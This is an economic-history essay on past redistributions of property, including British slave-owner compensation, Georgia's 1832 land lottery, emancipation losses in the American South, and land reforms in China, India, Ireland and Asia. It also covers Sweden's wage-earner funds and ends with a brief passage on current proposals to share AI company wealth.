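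The power to punish workers passed from planters and overseers to paid magistrates, as Griffith Hughes (2003) describes for Jamaica. Parliament initially provided salaries for no more than 100 magistrates, about one for every 8,000 people freed. Engerman reports that contemporaries thought the magistrates favoured the owners. In *The West Indies in 1837*, the abolitionists Joseph Sturge and Thomas Harvey complained that employers had sent people back to field work after they had been excused from it for years.

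The apprentices' labour was worth nearly as much to the owners as the cash. In a 1974 article, Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that slaveholders in the British colonies recovered most of the market value of the people they had held, with British taxpayers and the apprentices each bearing close to half. A rough calculation shows how a few years of labour could be worth so much. Suppose a field worker brings in the same profit every year for 25 years and the owner discounts future profits at 8 percent a year. The first six years then account for 43 percent of the worker's price. Added to the 44 percent in cash, this gives the owner 87 percent. That total is probably a little too high, because an apprentice worked fewer hours than a slave.

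Apprenticeship ended for everyone in the Caribbean on 1 August 1838, two years early for field workers. It ended at the Cape that December and in Mauritius in 1839. In the calculation above, losing the last two years cuts the value of the labour from 43 to 31 percent. Sturge and other campaigners had publicized floggings and the use of treadmills in colonial prisons, and in May 1838 the House of Commons narrowly voted for an early end, but the government refused to act on the vote. The colonial assemblies then ended the system themselves. Domestic servants and craftsmen were already due to become free in August 1838, and planters were afraid to try holding field workers for two more years while everyone else on the estate was free.

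The owners got no extra money for the two years of apprenticeship they lost. By then they had most of the cash and little left to bargain with, which fits Dewatripont and Roland's idea that each stage of a reform weakens resistance to the next. It also suggests that they might have accepted a shorter apprenticeship from the start. Antigua's planters had skipped it in 1834. Their island had so little spare land that they expected freed people would have to work for them.

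### Land and political power

The planters kept their land, but how much that helped them depended partly on whether other land was available. Historians usually hold that planters controlled freed people best where they could keep them from getting land, as Johnson (2009) summarizes in *A Modified Form of Slavery*. Where people could find a plot in the hills, many left the estates or worked on them only part-time. Engerman's figures show how differently sugar production developed. The payments per person are estimates, calculated as 44 percent of the price.

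| Colony | Average price of an enslaved person, 1823–30 | Payment to the owner | Square miles per 1,000 people | Change in sugar output, 1824–33 to 1839–46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados | £47 | £21 | 1.7 | +5.5% |
| Antigua | £33 | £15 | 3.1 | +8.7% |
| Nevis | £39 | £17 | 5.0 | −43.1% |
| Jamaica | £45 | £20 | 12.2 | −51.2% |
| Mauritius | £70 | £31 | 8.0 | +54.3% |
| Trinidad | £105 | £46 | 47.7 | +21.7% |
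| British Guiana | £115 | £51 | 832.4 | −43.0% |

Owners in Barbados received about £21 for each person freed and then produced slightly more sugar than before. Jamaica's owners received almost the same rate, but their output halved and did not recover until the 1930s. The amount of land per person doesn't fully explain the difference, since Nevis had much less than Jamaica and did nearly as badly.

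Mauritius and Trinidad had more land than Barbados, but their planters brought in workers on fixed contracts, mainly from India. Between 1834 and 1910 about 452,000 Indians went to Mauritius alone, more than six times the number of people freed there. British Guiana's planters did the same and regained their old output by the 1860s.

The planters also kept most of their political power, including control over most other colonial laws. The 1833 Act allowed colonies to bar apprentices from voting, and after 1838 property qualifications kept most freed people out. In the early 1860s Jamaica had only about 2,000 voters in a population of more than 400,000. Assemblies elected under these rules could tax the food and clothing that freed people bought, pass strict vagrancy laws and help pay for immigrant workers.

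### A price worth paying?

Defenders of the payment point out that it ended slavery without a war, and much sooner than many people had expected. Engerman reports that William Wilberforce and William Pitt thought slavery in the Caribbean might last some 200 years after the end of the slave trade, but it lasted 26. France and Denmark abolished slavery in 1848, the Netherlands in 1863 and Brazil in 1888. The United States abolished it after a civil war, with almost no compensation. Most governments that abolished slavery by legislation paid owners in some form. Beauvois lists cash payments by Britain, Sweden, Denmark, France and the Netherlands, and notes that several countries also made freed people work for their former owners.

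This is a strong argument for paying the owners something, but a weaker defence of the actual terms, since Stanley had first proposed a loan of £15 million. It also depends on a delay of a few years being a minor harm, and the people who served those years might have disagreed.

Critics object that the state rewarded the wrongdoers and gave their victims nothing. The Guardian's *More than money* (2024) contrasts the generous payments to planters with modern governments' reluctance even to discuss reparations. Compensation also implied that the owners had held their slaves by right, since the commissioners had to deduct the value of anyone held "contrary to Law" and paid for everyone else. Jamaica's government now wants a legal ruling on whether slavery was lawful, according to STV News' *Why Jamaica is asking the King for slavery reparations*.

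The payment may well have been both politically necessary and unjust. The theory of compensation explains why a government pays people who can block a reform, but it doesn't show that they deserve the money or that nobody else does. If Parliament had borrowed a second £20 million for the people freed, each would have received about £25. That was 500 days' pay at a shilling a day, a common wage for field work after 1838. In some places it was enough to rent or buy a plot and refuse bad terms from a planter. Planters would have opposed such a payment because they wanted workers who needed wages.

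Haitians had to pay for their freedom themselves. Enslaved people there had defeated the French and declared independence in 1804. In 1825 King Charles X of France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs for the former colonists in return for recognizing the country. Haiti's government agreed and had to borrow from French banks to make the first payment. France reduced the total to 90 million francs in 1838, but Haitians were still repaying loans connected with it in the twentieth century. The former colonists got compensation because France could threaten to attack with its navy. The money didn't buy their consent, since they had lost the war and could no longer block anything in Haiti.

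## Does the first distribution of property last?

A starting allocation can fade through ordinary saving, without anyone losing what they were given. Suppose two groups of equal size own 90 and 10 units of wealth, all of it earning 5 percent a year. If each group also saves 5 units of its wages every year, the poorer group's share rises from 10 percent to about 34 percent in 30 years. The share rises because the same yearly saving is much larger relative to 10 units than to 90.

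Without wages, both fortunes grow at the same rate and the poorer group's share stays at 10 percent. If the richer group instead earns 6 percent on its wealth and the poorer group earns 4, the share falls to about 6 percent.

| Assumptions | Richer group after 30 years | Poorer group after 30 years | Poorer group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both earn 5% and save 5 units of wages a year | 721 | 375 | 34% |
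| Both earn 5%, no wages | 389 | 43 | 10% |
| Returns of 6% and 4%, no wages | 517 | 32 | 6% |
| Both earn 5%, no wages, each spends half a unit a year | 356 | 10 | 3% |
| Both earn 5%, no wages, and a 1% yearly tax on wealth is divided equally between them | 344 | 88 | 20% |

The first row is rather generous, because 5 units is half of what the poorer group owns at the start, and rich people usually save more than poor people. If each group saved one unit a year, the poorer group's share would reach only 19 percent. The second row is also generous, because people without wages have to live off their capital. If each group spends just half a unit a year, the poorer group uses up its whole return and its wealth never grows.

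Unequal returns are common in practice. *From Gravity to Confinement* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of redistribution, cites Norwegian records in which households near the top of the wealth distribution earned returns 18 percentage points higher than those near the bottom, nine times the gap in the table. But people near the bottom often have debts and own little besides a bank account, so their returns are a poor guide to what they would earn on a farm or a block of shares.

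The row with the tax leaves out how people would react to it. *From Gravity to Confinement* cites research finding that a 1.2-percentage-point cut in Denmark's wealth tax in 1989 raised the wealth of moderately rich households by about 20 percent over eight years. Roughly half of that increase came from the tax they no longer paid, so they presumably also saved more.

The table also leaves out children. If richer couples have four children, poorer couples have two, and everyone marries within their own group, the ratio of richer to poorer wealth per person halves in one generation, from 9 to 4.5.

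The calculation also assumes that people keep what they are given and that nothing else about them matters. To test this, economists look for episodes in which people suddenly gained or lost wealth for reasons that had little to do with them. Some ask whether the assets stayed with the people who received them, others whether families kept their standing through skills and connections, and others whether the institutions built around an allocation outlived it.

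### Land won in a lottery

In 1832 Georgia held a lottery to give away land it was taking from the Cherokee, whom it later expelled. White men who had lived in the state for three years got one draw, or two if they had a wife or young children, and nearly all of them registered. Enslaved and free Black people could not take part. Officials put about 85,000 names in one drum and slips for 18,309 parcels of 160 acres in another, along with enough blank slips to match the names. Winners did not have to farm or even visit their parcels, and they could sell their claims at once.

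Bleakley and Ferrie (2013), in *Up from Poverty?*, traced more than 14,000 eligible fathers in the 1850 census and compared those whose names matched the published list of lottery winners with the rest. After 18 years the winners were still about $700 richer on average, which was close to the value of a parcel and about five years' pay for an unskilled labourer.

But the poorest third of winners were as poor as the poorest third of losers. Most of the gain went to the upper half, so wealth was more unequal among the winners than among the losers. Bleakley and Ferrie had expected wealth to be less unequal among the winners if poor farmers lacked only the money to get started, since a parcel was worth enough to set up a landless man on a farm. They think people differed in their ability to hold on to wealth, for example in patience or skill at running a farm, but they did not measure these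 traits. Also, the only wealth recorded in the 1850 census was land and slaves, so a poor winner who had put his money into cattle and tools would look as if he had lost it.

Bleakley and Ferrie's *Shocking Behavior* (2015) follows the winners' sons to 1880 and finds no clear difference from other men's sons in wealth, literacy or occupation. Winners had slightly more children than losers but were no more likely to send them to school, and the winners' grandchildren were, if anything, slightly less likely to attend.

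Dividing the prize among heirs explains some of this. Split equally among a typical winner's children, it came to about $140 each. The data cannot firmly rule out that the sons still had an extra $140 in 1870, but they do rule out a much larger amount. At 3 percent a year, $140 would have grown to about $250 between 1850 and 1870, so the prize did not compound as wealth does in the table. The Civil War had wiped out slave wealth by 1870, but the sons of winners were no richer in 1860 either. The 1860 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the fathers were probably still alive and had not yet left their sons anything.

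Richer fathers in these families did tend to have richer sons. A father who was 10 percent richer in 1850 typically had a son who was between 1.3 and 2.8 percent richer in 1870. Money won by chance had no such effect, so most of the link probably came from other things that fathers passed on. *The Long Run Effects of Parental Wealth Shocks on Children* (2024) reports something similar for American homesteaders who found oil on their land. Their children did not get noticeably more education, although they were three percentage points more likely to end up living in a city.

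### Fortunes lost in the Civil War

About half of the wealth of the American South before the Civil War consisted of enslaved people. Emancipation cancelled that half, almost entirely without compensation. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38 percent at the median and by 75 percent at the 90th percentile.

Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, studied how emancipation affected slaveholders' descendants. They compared households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. They could not observe slaveholding directly for most households, so they used surnames that larger slaveholders in the same county tended to have. Near the top of the wealth distribution, households with these surnames had about 15 percent less wealth in 1870 than equally rich households without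 them. Because both groups included slaveholders and non-slaveholders, the implied loss for an actual slaveholder was larger, about 38 percent.

By 1900 the sons of slaveholders had caught up, and in the richest families they were slightly ahead. Ager and colleagues were more cautious in the version published in 2021, writing that the sons had "almost entirely recovered" and that the grandsons had fully converged by 1940.

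The evidence for the sons' recovery relies on an indirect measure of wealth. The 1900 census did not record wealth, so Ager and colleagues gave each son the typical 1870 wealth of people with his occupation in his county or state. Two farmers in the same county therefore count as equally rich, even if one has ten times as much land. A slaveholder's son who farmed fewer acres than his neighbour could still seem to have recovered.

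Marriage may have helped these families. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry other slaveholders' daughters, and their fathers-in-law had usually lost less than their own fathers. In North Carolina, more than 60 percent of the owners of the new textile mills came from prominent planter or farming families. Ager and colleagues reach this explanation partly by ruling out others. Greater enterprise does not seem to explain the recovery, because the sons also recovered in towns, where the comparison families had been merchants and manufacturers and were presumably just as enterprising.

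The planters had also kept their land. Some Northern politicians wanted to confiscate the large estates and divide them among the freed people, but by 1866 this was no longer possible. So the slaveholders' sons recovered after losing one kind of property, while society's other property rules still suited them.

### Families that lost land as well

China's communists went much further. They took land from landlords and rich peasants around 1950, and the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 closed schools and universities, which kept the old elite from passing on its advantage through education. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina et al., 2020) combines archival records of the land reform with modern surveys. It finds that the revolutions made people more equal for a time, but that the grandchildren of the old elite now earn 16 percent more than other people and have about 11 percent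 more years of schooling.

The descendants of the old elite could not have inherited the land, so Alesina and colleagues point to attitudes and knowledge that parents taught at home, and to networks of relatives that survived the revolutions. The old ranking of families partly returned, but the 16 percent gap is surely much smaller than the gap between a landlord and his tenants in the 1940s.

After the Ming dynasty fell in 1644, elite families in central China also recovered from the destruction, according to Shiue and Keller's *People versus Places* (2025). Families that had suffered more seem to have steered their sons towards the civil service examinations. But the areas with the most destruction did badly for a long time.

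Families do not always recover from losing property. When the Swedish crown took back land it had granted to nobles in the late seventeenth century, it harmed their families for generations. In the Cape Colony, as described earlier, slaveholders' losses also harmed their children. Very large fortunes also tend to disappear without any reset. InvestmentNews' *What history says about the fleeting fortunes of America's wealthiest families* (2025) reports on research that followed rich Americans from 1850 to 1940 and found that many lost their place at the top and their descendants rarely regained it. This conflicts less than it seems to with the findings on slaveholders' sons, because someone can drop out of the richest 1 percent and still be a prosperous lawyer.

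### When the institutions outlast the owners

In India, the British allocation of land rights seems to have mattered long after the state abolished it. As the British took over tax collection in different parts of the country, they had to decide who would owe the land tax. In Bengal and some other areas they chose landlords, who could set the peasants' terms, evict those who did not pay, and keep whatever remained after the tax. In much of the south and west they dealt directly with the cultivators and gave them title to their fields. In parts of the north, each village was responsible for the tax as a body.

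*History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (Banerjee and Iyer 2005) compared 166 districts after independence. In districts without landlords, wheat yields were 23 percent higher and infant mortality 40 percent lower. Because the British might have put landlords in places with worse prospects, the paper also estimated the difference using only the variation that came from when districts fell under British control. Officials' opinions about landlords changed over time, and districts taken over between 1820 and 1856 were much more likely to get a system without them. The results were similar. The difference also appeared among 35 districts chosen so that each landlord district bordered one without landlords.

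By then India had abolished both the land tax and the landlords' role in collecting it, and land ownership in the two kinds of district had become much more similar. So the old owners' continued hold on the land cannot explain much of the gap. Banerjee and Iyer suspect that class hostility survived and made it hard for people in landlord districts to act together to demand public money. The gap widened fastest between 1965 and 1980, when the government was investing heavily in the countryside and farmers were adopting new high-yielding seeds. States with more landlord districts spent less on development. But the data do not show exactly how the old system had this effect.

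Other economists dispute the finding. *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India* finds that districts without landlords were already ahead before independence, which fits poorly with an explanation based on public spending after 1965. Critics have also argued that Banerjee and Iyer misclassified the Central Provinces, and that the harm to farming disappears once this is corrected. This objection is serious because the modern state covering most of that area supplied 14 of the 52 districts in the landlord group.

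*The Colonial Legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir 2024) extended the data to 2011. The gap in irrigation had closed, and the gap in wheat yields had shrunk by nearly half. But the gap in fertilizer use had more than doubled, and the combined yield of 13 major crops was still about 20 percent higher in districts without landlords. When Iyer and Weir used the dates of British control, as the earlier study had, wheat was the only yield for which the difference was still statistically clear. They credit the progress on irrigation to a programme that finished canals in places that lacked them. Fertilizer subsidies went to farmers everywhere, so the districts already using the most fertilizer gained the most.

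### How an elite replaces the power it has lost

In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) use incentives to explain why the rules of an old order survive a change of regime, which neither family talent nor asset ownership fully explains. They distinguish legal power, such as the right to vote, from informal power, which people gain by bribing officials, taking over political parties or using armed gangs. In their model, whichever side has more power in total sets the economic rules.

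Suppose ten landowners employ 1,000 workers, each of whom produces one unit a year. If employers have to compete for workers, the workers receive everything they produce. If the landowners can hold wages down, a tenth of the output is lost through inefficiency and the workers get 60 percent of the rest. Each worker then loses 0.46 units and each landowner gains

(1 − 0.6) × 0.9 × 1,000 / 10 = 36 units.

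The workers lose 460 units altogether and the landowners gain only 360. But each landowner has nearly 80 times as much at stake as each worker, and ten landowners can organize more easily than a thousand workers.

Now suppose the workers gain the vote, which gives them 20 extra units of power. If each unit of money buys the landowners two units of informal power, they can cancel the effect of the vote by spending ten more units. In the simplest version of the model, they do. Each landowner keeps contributing until spending more would no longer improve his side's chance of winning enough to justify the cost. That chance depends on the difference between the two sides' total power, so the landowners restore the old difference. The workers can vote, but they are no more likely to get the rules they want, and the country wastes more money on bribes and gangs.

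This holds only if informal power is as easy to buy under democracy as before. If it becomes harder, the landowners offset only part of their loss. A moderately stronger democracy can make matters worse, because the elite has more to lose, but a strong enough democracy becomes permanent.

Acemoglu and Robinson have the American South in mind. Black men gained the vote after the Civil War, but white elites took it away again through legal restrictions, intimidation and lynching. Planters also obtained laws that made it harder for workers to leave. Large plantations and low wages lasted until the middle of the twentieth century. Any plantation owner would have had an incentive to hold wages down, so this system could have continued even if every plantation had changed hands.

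The landowners in the model keep their land, as most Southern planters did. A reset that takes the land reduces both what an elite can spend on politics and what it gains from cheap labour. Acemoglu and Robinson likewise predict that elites will dominate less when they have less to gain, and they suggest reforming several institutions at once. Japan and Taiwan came closer to this than the American South did. Tenants there received the land, and many then voted to protect the new order.

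### Why the findings seem to conflict

Winning the lottery had no clear effect on the winners' sons, and the slaveholders' losses had little effect on their sons. Both results make sense if a family's position depends more on skills and connections than on how much money one generation has. An ordinary winner in Georgia got land but no new relatives or business partners, and the slaveholders kept their friends when they lost much of their wealth. Skills and connections also help explain why the old Chinese elite could recover without land.

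The Indian study compares places rather than families. A landlord's grandson in Bengal may have done well as a lawyer in Calcutta while the district his family once controlled fell behind. Research on the American South shows the same difference between families and places. Slaveholders' sons caught up with other rich white Southerners, but they had stayed in a region that was falling behind. When Ager and colleagues compared Southern families with equally rich Northern ones, about a quarter of the fathers' losses still showed up in their sons and a tenth in their grandsons.

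Some of the disagreement remains, because skills and connections do not explain why Sweden's nobles failed to recover when the descendants of China's landlords did, and because the Indian result depends on contested classifications. Anyone planning a reset also has little evidence about what happens when a whole class receives property. In Georgia's lottery, only about a fifth of the draws won land, and the winners went on living under the same laws as everyone else, so the results mainly show what happens when some people receive property by luck. Russia gave vouchers to nearly everyone, and ownership still became highly concentrated, but its laws gave small shareholders little protection.

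## Can large holdings be redistributed without defeat, occupation or collapse?

Most of the resets described so far began after the old owners had lost the government that protected them. An American general was running Japan, and Taiwan's rulers had come from the mainland and had no obligations to the island's landlords. In Russia and Czechoslovakia, the firms belonged to a state whose ruling party had just fallen. The main exception is Britain's abolition of slavery in 1833, when slaveholders received £20 million in compensation.

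The best-known land reforms are a biased sample, because they are the ones governments completed, mostly where landowners were too weak to resist. A settled democracy could copy Japan's retention limit and village commissions, but its landowners would still have allies in parliament and the courts. Landowners' weakness may also explain why the reforms lasted, since Japan's landlords never regained enough power to take the land back.

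### Which governments take land

The political scientist Michael Albertus has collected some of the broadest evidence on this question. *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, a chapter of his book *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), gives two conditions for redistribution. The first is a split between rulers and landowners. Rulers who don't depend on landowners can take their land to remove a dangerous rival and to show their own supporters whose side they are on. The second is that few institutions can stop the rulers. In many countries a legislature has cut off the money for land reform, a court has struck it down, or officials friendly to landowners have failed to carry it out. Both conditions are most common under autocracy, and Albertus concludes that democracy has often protected large landowners. He thinks peasant protest seldom causes redistribution by itself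 and more often affects who gets the land once rulers have decided to act.

Another chapter, *Latin America in Comparative Perspective*, counts 54 episodes of land redistribution in 45 countries outside Latin America since 1900. More than 80 percent took place under both conditions, and most of the others were minor. This figure alone shows little, because 80 percent of all governments might also have met both conditions. Albertus therefore also compares countries and years with and without redistribution, and finds that redistribution was more likely where both conditions were met.

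The conditions that allow redistribution can be brief, as they were in Portugal. After a military coup ended the dictatorship in 1974, a radical provisional government expropriated about a million hectares in the south. By September 1975 a rival faction of officers had taken over and stalled the programme, according to an account from the University at Buffalo.

Part of Albertus's result follows from his definitions. Kay (2019) explains in *Land Reform in Latin America* that Albertus counts a reform as redistribution only if owners get less than the market value of their land. If the state pays the full price or more, Albertus calls it "land negotiation". A democracy that fully compensates its landowners therefore can't count as redistributing, however much land changes hands. Kay also asks how many autocracies prevented land reforms or reversed them.

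Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubasoglu (2019), in *The political economy of land reform enactments*, examine 372 major land reforms in 165 countries and find instead that transitions to democracy make reforms in favour of the poor more likely. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a country that has just become democratic has also just changed its rulers. But Bhattacharya and colleagues also find more such reforms after the chief executive's politics shift to the left, which an ordinary election can bring about.

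In *Land Power* (2025), Albertus covers two centuries of changes in landownership, including settlers' seizure of Indigenous land. He told Saleh (2025), in *Land, The First Frontier*, that such changes often happen when a new regime has some rivalry with landowners. He also said that governments that set up collective farms have a reason to withhold secure property rights, because this keeps farmers dependent on them. A ruler strong enough to take land from its owners may also be able to control the people who receive it.

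### Ireland: a price that both sides would accept

Ireland comes closest to a large reset under an established parliament. In 1879 Irish tenants began the Land War, a campaign of rent strikes and boycotts against their landlords. In 1881 the British Parliament set up courts that could fix rents, and the courts usually lowered them. Landlords still had allies in the Conservative government and the House of Lords but could no longer count on their income.

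By 1902 two movements wanted the state to force landlords to sell: the United Irish League in the south and west, and a tenants' campaign in Ulster led by T. W. Russell, a unionist member of parliament. Landlords opposed compulsion because they expected to get lower prices under it. Representatives of landlords and tenants met that December and agreed on a voluntary scheme, which became the basis of the 1903 Act. Historians used to credit the landlord who proposed the meeting. Cosgrove (2008), in *The Wyndham Land Act, 1903*, gives more weight to the two campaigns, which had made a compulsory law a real possibility.

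Under the *Irish Land Act 1903*, the state lent tenants the whole purchase price of their land. For each £100 borrowed, they paid £3.25 a year for about 68 years, of which £2.75 was interest and £0.50 was principal. If a court had recently fixed the rent, officials had to approve any price that made the yearly payment 10 to 30 percent lower than the rent. The landlord got cash, plus a 12 percent bonus from the state.

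Suppose a tenant pays £50 a year in rent and buys at 22 times that amount, the average price according to *Land Purchase Acts of 1903 and 1909*. The price is £1,100, and his yearly payment is £35.75, 28 percent less than his rent. The landlord receives the £1,100 plus a bonus of £132. The trustees of the Duke of Leinster, who sold his estate in November 1903, put some of the proceeds into city and railway stocks that yielded about 3.5 percent. At that rate, the landlord's £1,232 brings in £43 a year. This is less than the old rent, but he no longer has to collect rent or worry that a court will reduce it. The landlord gets more than the tenant pays because the government could borrow cheaply and taxpayers paid for the bonus.

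Landlords could also get cheap credit by selling the land around their own houses to the state and buying it back with a loan on the same terms as the tenants'. By March 1921, owners had sold or agreed to sell 9,410 estates for £83.6 million. Under this act and its 1909 successor, tenants bought about 60 percent of all Irish holdings. *Capitalising on the Irish Land Question* (Foley-Fisher and McLaughlin, 2015) estimates that all the Irish purchase schemes together transferred more than three quarters of the island's land.

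The scheme nearly failed because it was so popular. George Wyndham, the minister responsible, had expected sales of about £5 million a year, but actual sales were far higher. The government raised the money by selling stock that paid 2.75 percent, and investors would not pay full price for it. If £100 of stock sells for £90, the government has to issue £111 of stock to pay a landlord £100, but the tenant's payments cover the interest on only £100. Irish local taxpayers were liable for much of the difference. Some sellers waited years for their money, and officials did not clear the backlog until the late 1920s. The 1909 Act therefore paid landlords in stock instead of cash, and the average price fell to 19 years' rent.

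The Irish scheme also did little for people who had no farm to buy. Labourers, evicted tenants and farmers' younger sons wanted a share of the large grazing farms, and from 1906 to 1909 many of them joined the Ranch War, driving cattle off the land. Among tenants, those with the most land gained the most. On the Leinster estate, 77 of the 506 buyers accounted for more than half of the purchase money.

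Britain bore part of the cost of the loans. In 1932 a new Irish government stopped passing farmers' payments on to London, and in 1938 Britain settled its claim for £10 million. But the Irish state kept collecting from the farmers at a reduced rate. Its finance department had warned that abolishing the payments would make every title to land insecure, according to History Ireland's *When Dev defaulted*.

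### Sweden: new shares instead of old ones

Sweden's wage-earner funds tested whether a democracy can transfer control of industry. Swedish unions had long demanded equal pay for equal work across the country. This held back wages in the most profitable firms, whose shareholders kept the difference. In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the main union confederation, proposed that larger companies issue new shares worth 20 percent of their profits each year to union-controlled funds.

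No money would leave the company. A firm worth 1,000 with a profit of 100 would issue shares worth 20, so the old owners' stake would shrink from 100 percent to 1,000/1,020, or about 98 percent. If the firm stayed equally profitable, after n years they would hold

(1/1.02)ⁿ,

which falls to one half after 35 years. With profits of 20 percent a year it would take only about 18. Existing shareholders would keep every share they had, but they would get nothing for the loss of control. Meidner was open about wanting to take power away from the old owners.

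The union confederation adopted the plan in 1976. That September the Social Democrats lost power after more than four decades in office, partly because of the funds and a dispute over nuclear energy. They returned to office in 1982 with a much weaker version of the plan. On 4 October 1983 about 75,000 people, many of them business owners and managers, marched against it in Stockholm. Parliament passed it that December. During the debate, a photographer caught the Social Democratic finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a rhyme in which he called the funds rubbish.

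The 1983 law replaced the compulsory share issues with a tax on high profits and a small payroll levy. Five regional funds used the money to buy listed shares at market prices until 1990. No fund could hold more than 8 percent of the votes in a company, and together the funds ended up with only a few percent of the stock market. A centre-right coalition won the 1991 election, abolished the funds, and spent much of their money on research foundations and venture capital companies.

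The opposition was well organized and well financed, but the funds also never had majority support in the polls, and even many union members were unenthusiastic. Meidner's plan gave workers no shares of their own to sell or leave to their children, so few people had a personal reason to fight the funds' closure, whereas Irish tenants who had bought their farms would have fought to keep them.

### The American South: a defeated class gets its land back

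The Southern planters had just lost a war, so if the selection argument is right, they should have been easy to expropriate. In January 1865 General William Sherman set aside a strip of coast from South Carolina to northern Florida for freed people, in plots of up to 40 acres. He did this after consulting Black ministers in Savannah, and partly to stop thousands of refugees from following his army. By June, about 40,000 people had settled on some 400,000 acres. In March Congress had also created the Freedmen's Bureau, which could rent confiscated or abandoned land to freed people, with an option to buy.

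Sherman's order gave the settlers only a right of possession, and Congress had yet to decide on full ownership. President Abraham Lincoln was assassinated in April. His successor, Andrew Johnson, was a Southerner who wanted to restore the Southern states quickly. From May he pardoned former Confederates and gave them back their property, except for the people they had enslaved. General Oliver Howard, who headed the Bureau, at first told his agents to keep the land for freed people despite the pardons. Johnson overruled him in September, and in October Howard had to tell the settlers on Edisto Island to come to terms with the old owners. One settler replied that Howard was asking him to forgive a man who had tied him to a tree and given him 39 lashes.

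By the end of 1866 the planters had recovered nearly all the land. They had lost their army, but Johnson restored their political protection. The freed people could not yet vote, and many Northern politicians who opposed slavery were still reluctant to confiscate land.

Some freed people nearby did keep their farms. Around Beaufort, in South Carolina, the federal government had seized estates for unpaid taxes during the war and sold part of the land, including plots for Black buyers. These buyers held full legal title, and in 1878 the Supreme Court upheld such a sale in a case brought against Robert Smalls, a Black congressman who had bought a house in the town. The former owners on this part of the coast were much like those elsewhere, so the legal form of a transfer seems to have mattered too.

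### The Philippines, India and South Vietnam

*The greatest good for the greatest number*, a history of US efforts to promote land reform in much of Asia, observes that similar methods had very different results. Landlords' ties to the government held reform back in different ways in the Philippines, India and South Vietnam.

In the Philippines, the land reform law of 1963 let landowners keep up to 75 hectares, 25 times Korea's limit, and exempted plantations of export crops such as sugar. President Ferdinand Marcos lowered the limit to seven hectares in 1972, after declaring martial law, but only for rice and corn land farmed by tenants. After democracy returned in 1986, landowning families filled Congress, and the new president, Corazon Aquino, came from a family that owned Hacienda Luisita, a sugar estate of more than 4,000 hectares.

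The law that Aquino signed in 1988 covered all farmland and promised owners a fair price, partly in cash and partly in bonds. It let owners keep five hectares, plus three for each child who farmed. It also let companies give farmworkers shares instead of land, and Hacienda Luisita, her family's estate, took this option. The workers were to receive a third of the company's shares over 30 years, which left the family in control. In 2011 the Supreme Court ordered the company to distribute the land instead. The government eventually reported distributing more than four million hectares nationwide, but much of this was public land.

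Ledesma (1980), in *Land Reform in East and Southeast Asia*, offers a more practical explanation, which is that Taiwan already had detailed land records and local bodies able to carry out the reform, whereas the Philippines was less well prepared. But landowners who influence officials can also keep land records from improving, so the two explanations overlap.

India carried out one land reform and largely failed at the next. In the 1950s its states abolished the zamindars, the landlords through whom the British had collected the land tax, and paid them compensation. The zamindars had been close to the colonial government, and the ruling Congress party did not depend on them. When courts objected, parliament amended the constitution. From around 1960 the states also limited how much land owners could keep, but this threatened the prosperous farmers who organized the Congress vote in the villages.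 State politicians set the limits high and delayed them, so families had time to divide their land among relatives or register it under false names. By the early 2000s, officials had redistributed less than 2 percent of India's farmland this way. Kerala did much better under elected left-wing governments, which gave more than a million tenants ownership of their land or house plots, so democracy alone doesn't explain the failure elsewhere.

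South Vietnam's first land reform law, in 1956, let landlords keep 100 hectares, and only about one tenant in ten received land. The communists had already given peasants land for free in many areas, so some of them had to pay for fields they regarded as their own. Chiang and colleagues count the second law, of 1970, as only partly carried out. This seems too harsh, since it gave tenants about a million hectares within a few years. By then the war had driven many landlords out of the countryside, and American aid helped compensate them. South Vietnam collapsed in 1975.

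### Were the owners weak, or were the terms generous?

| Case | Owners' political position | What owners were offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1903 | Allies in government, but courts controlled rents | About 22 years' rent in cash, plus 12% | Most tenants bought their farms under this act and the next |
| Sweden, 1975 plan | Strong business lobby and opposition parties | Nothing for their loss of control | Never became law |
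| Sweden, 1983 law | The same | Market price for shares | Small funds, abolished after the 1991 election |
| American South, 1865 | Defeated, then protected by the president | Nothing | Owners recovered nearly all the land |
| Philippines, 1988 | Landowners in Congress and the presidency | A fair price, partly in bonds | Slow, with many exceptions |
| India, limits from about 1960 | Close to state governments | Usually less than market value | Less than 2% of farmland |
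| South Vietnam, 1970 | Weakened by war | Two and a half harvests, in cash and bonds | About a million hectares |

The owners' strength explains more of these results than the terms they were offered. Filipino landowners resisted although the law promised them a fair price, while Japan's landlords lost their land for almost nothing. This argument would be circular if owners were called strong only because they won. The comparison within India avoids that problem, because the zamindars' distance from Congress and the richer farmers' closeness to it were visible beforehand.

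The theory of compensation suggests that the two explanations are connected. Suppose an owner has land worth 100 and will get nothing if he fights a reform and loses. He should refuse any offer below 80 if he thinks he has an 80 percent chance of stopping the reform, but he should accept 10 if he thinks his chance is only 10 percent. Generous terms can therefore persuade even strong owners to accept reform, but only if the state can afford them and owners believe it will pay. The Irish landlords still had enough power to demand a high price, and the threat of compulsion gave them a reason to sell.

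This reasoning is weaker when owners value control of their property more than the income from it. Swedish business fought the 1983 law because it feared that later governments would expand the funds, even though the funds had to buy shares at the market price. The reasoning is also weaker for Filipino landowners whose estates helped them win seats in Congress.

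## Which current plans for sharing AI wealth resemble past resets?

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan comes closest to a property reset. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, released on 18 June 2026, would put half the stock of large American AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned fund that holds assets for the public) without compensating existing shareholders. OpenAI has proposed a public fund on milder terms, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly suggested giving the government 5 percent of the company. In South Korea, a presidential official wants to pay citizens a dividend out of AI profits.

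Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) describes a public AI fund as still only an idea under discussion in October 2026.

### Half of every class of share

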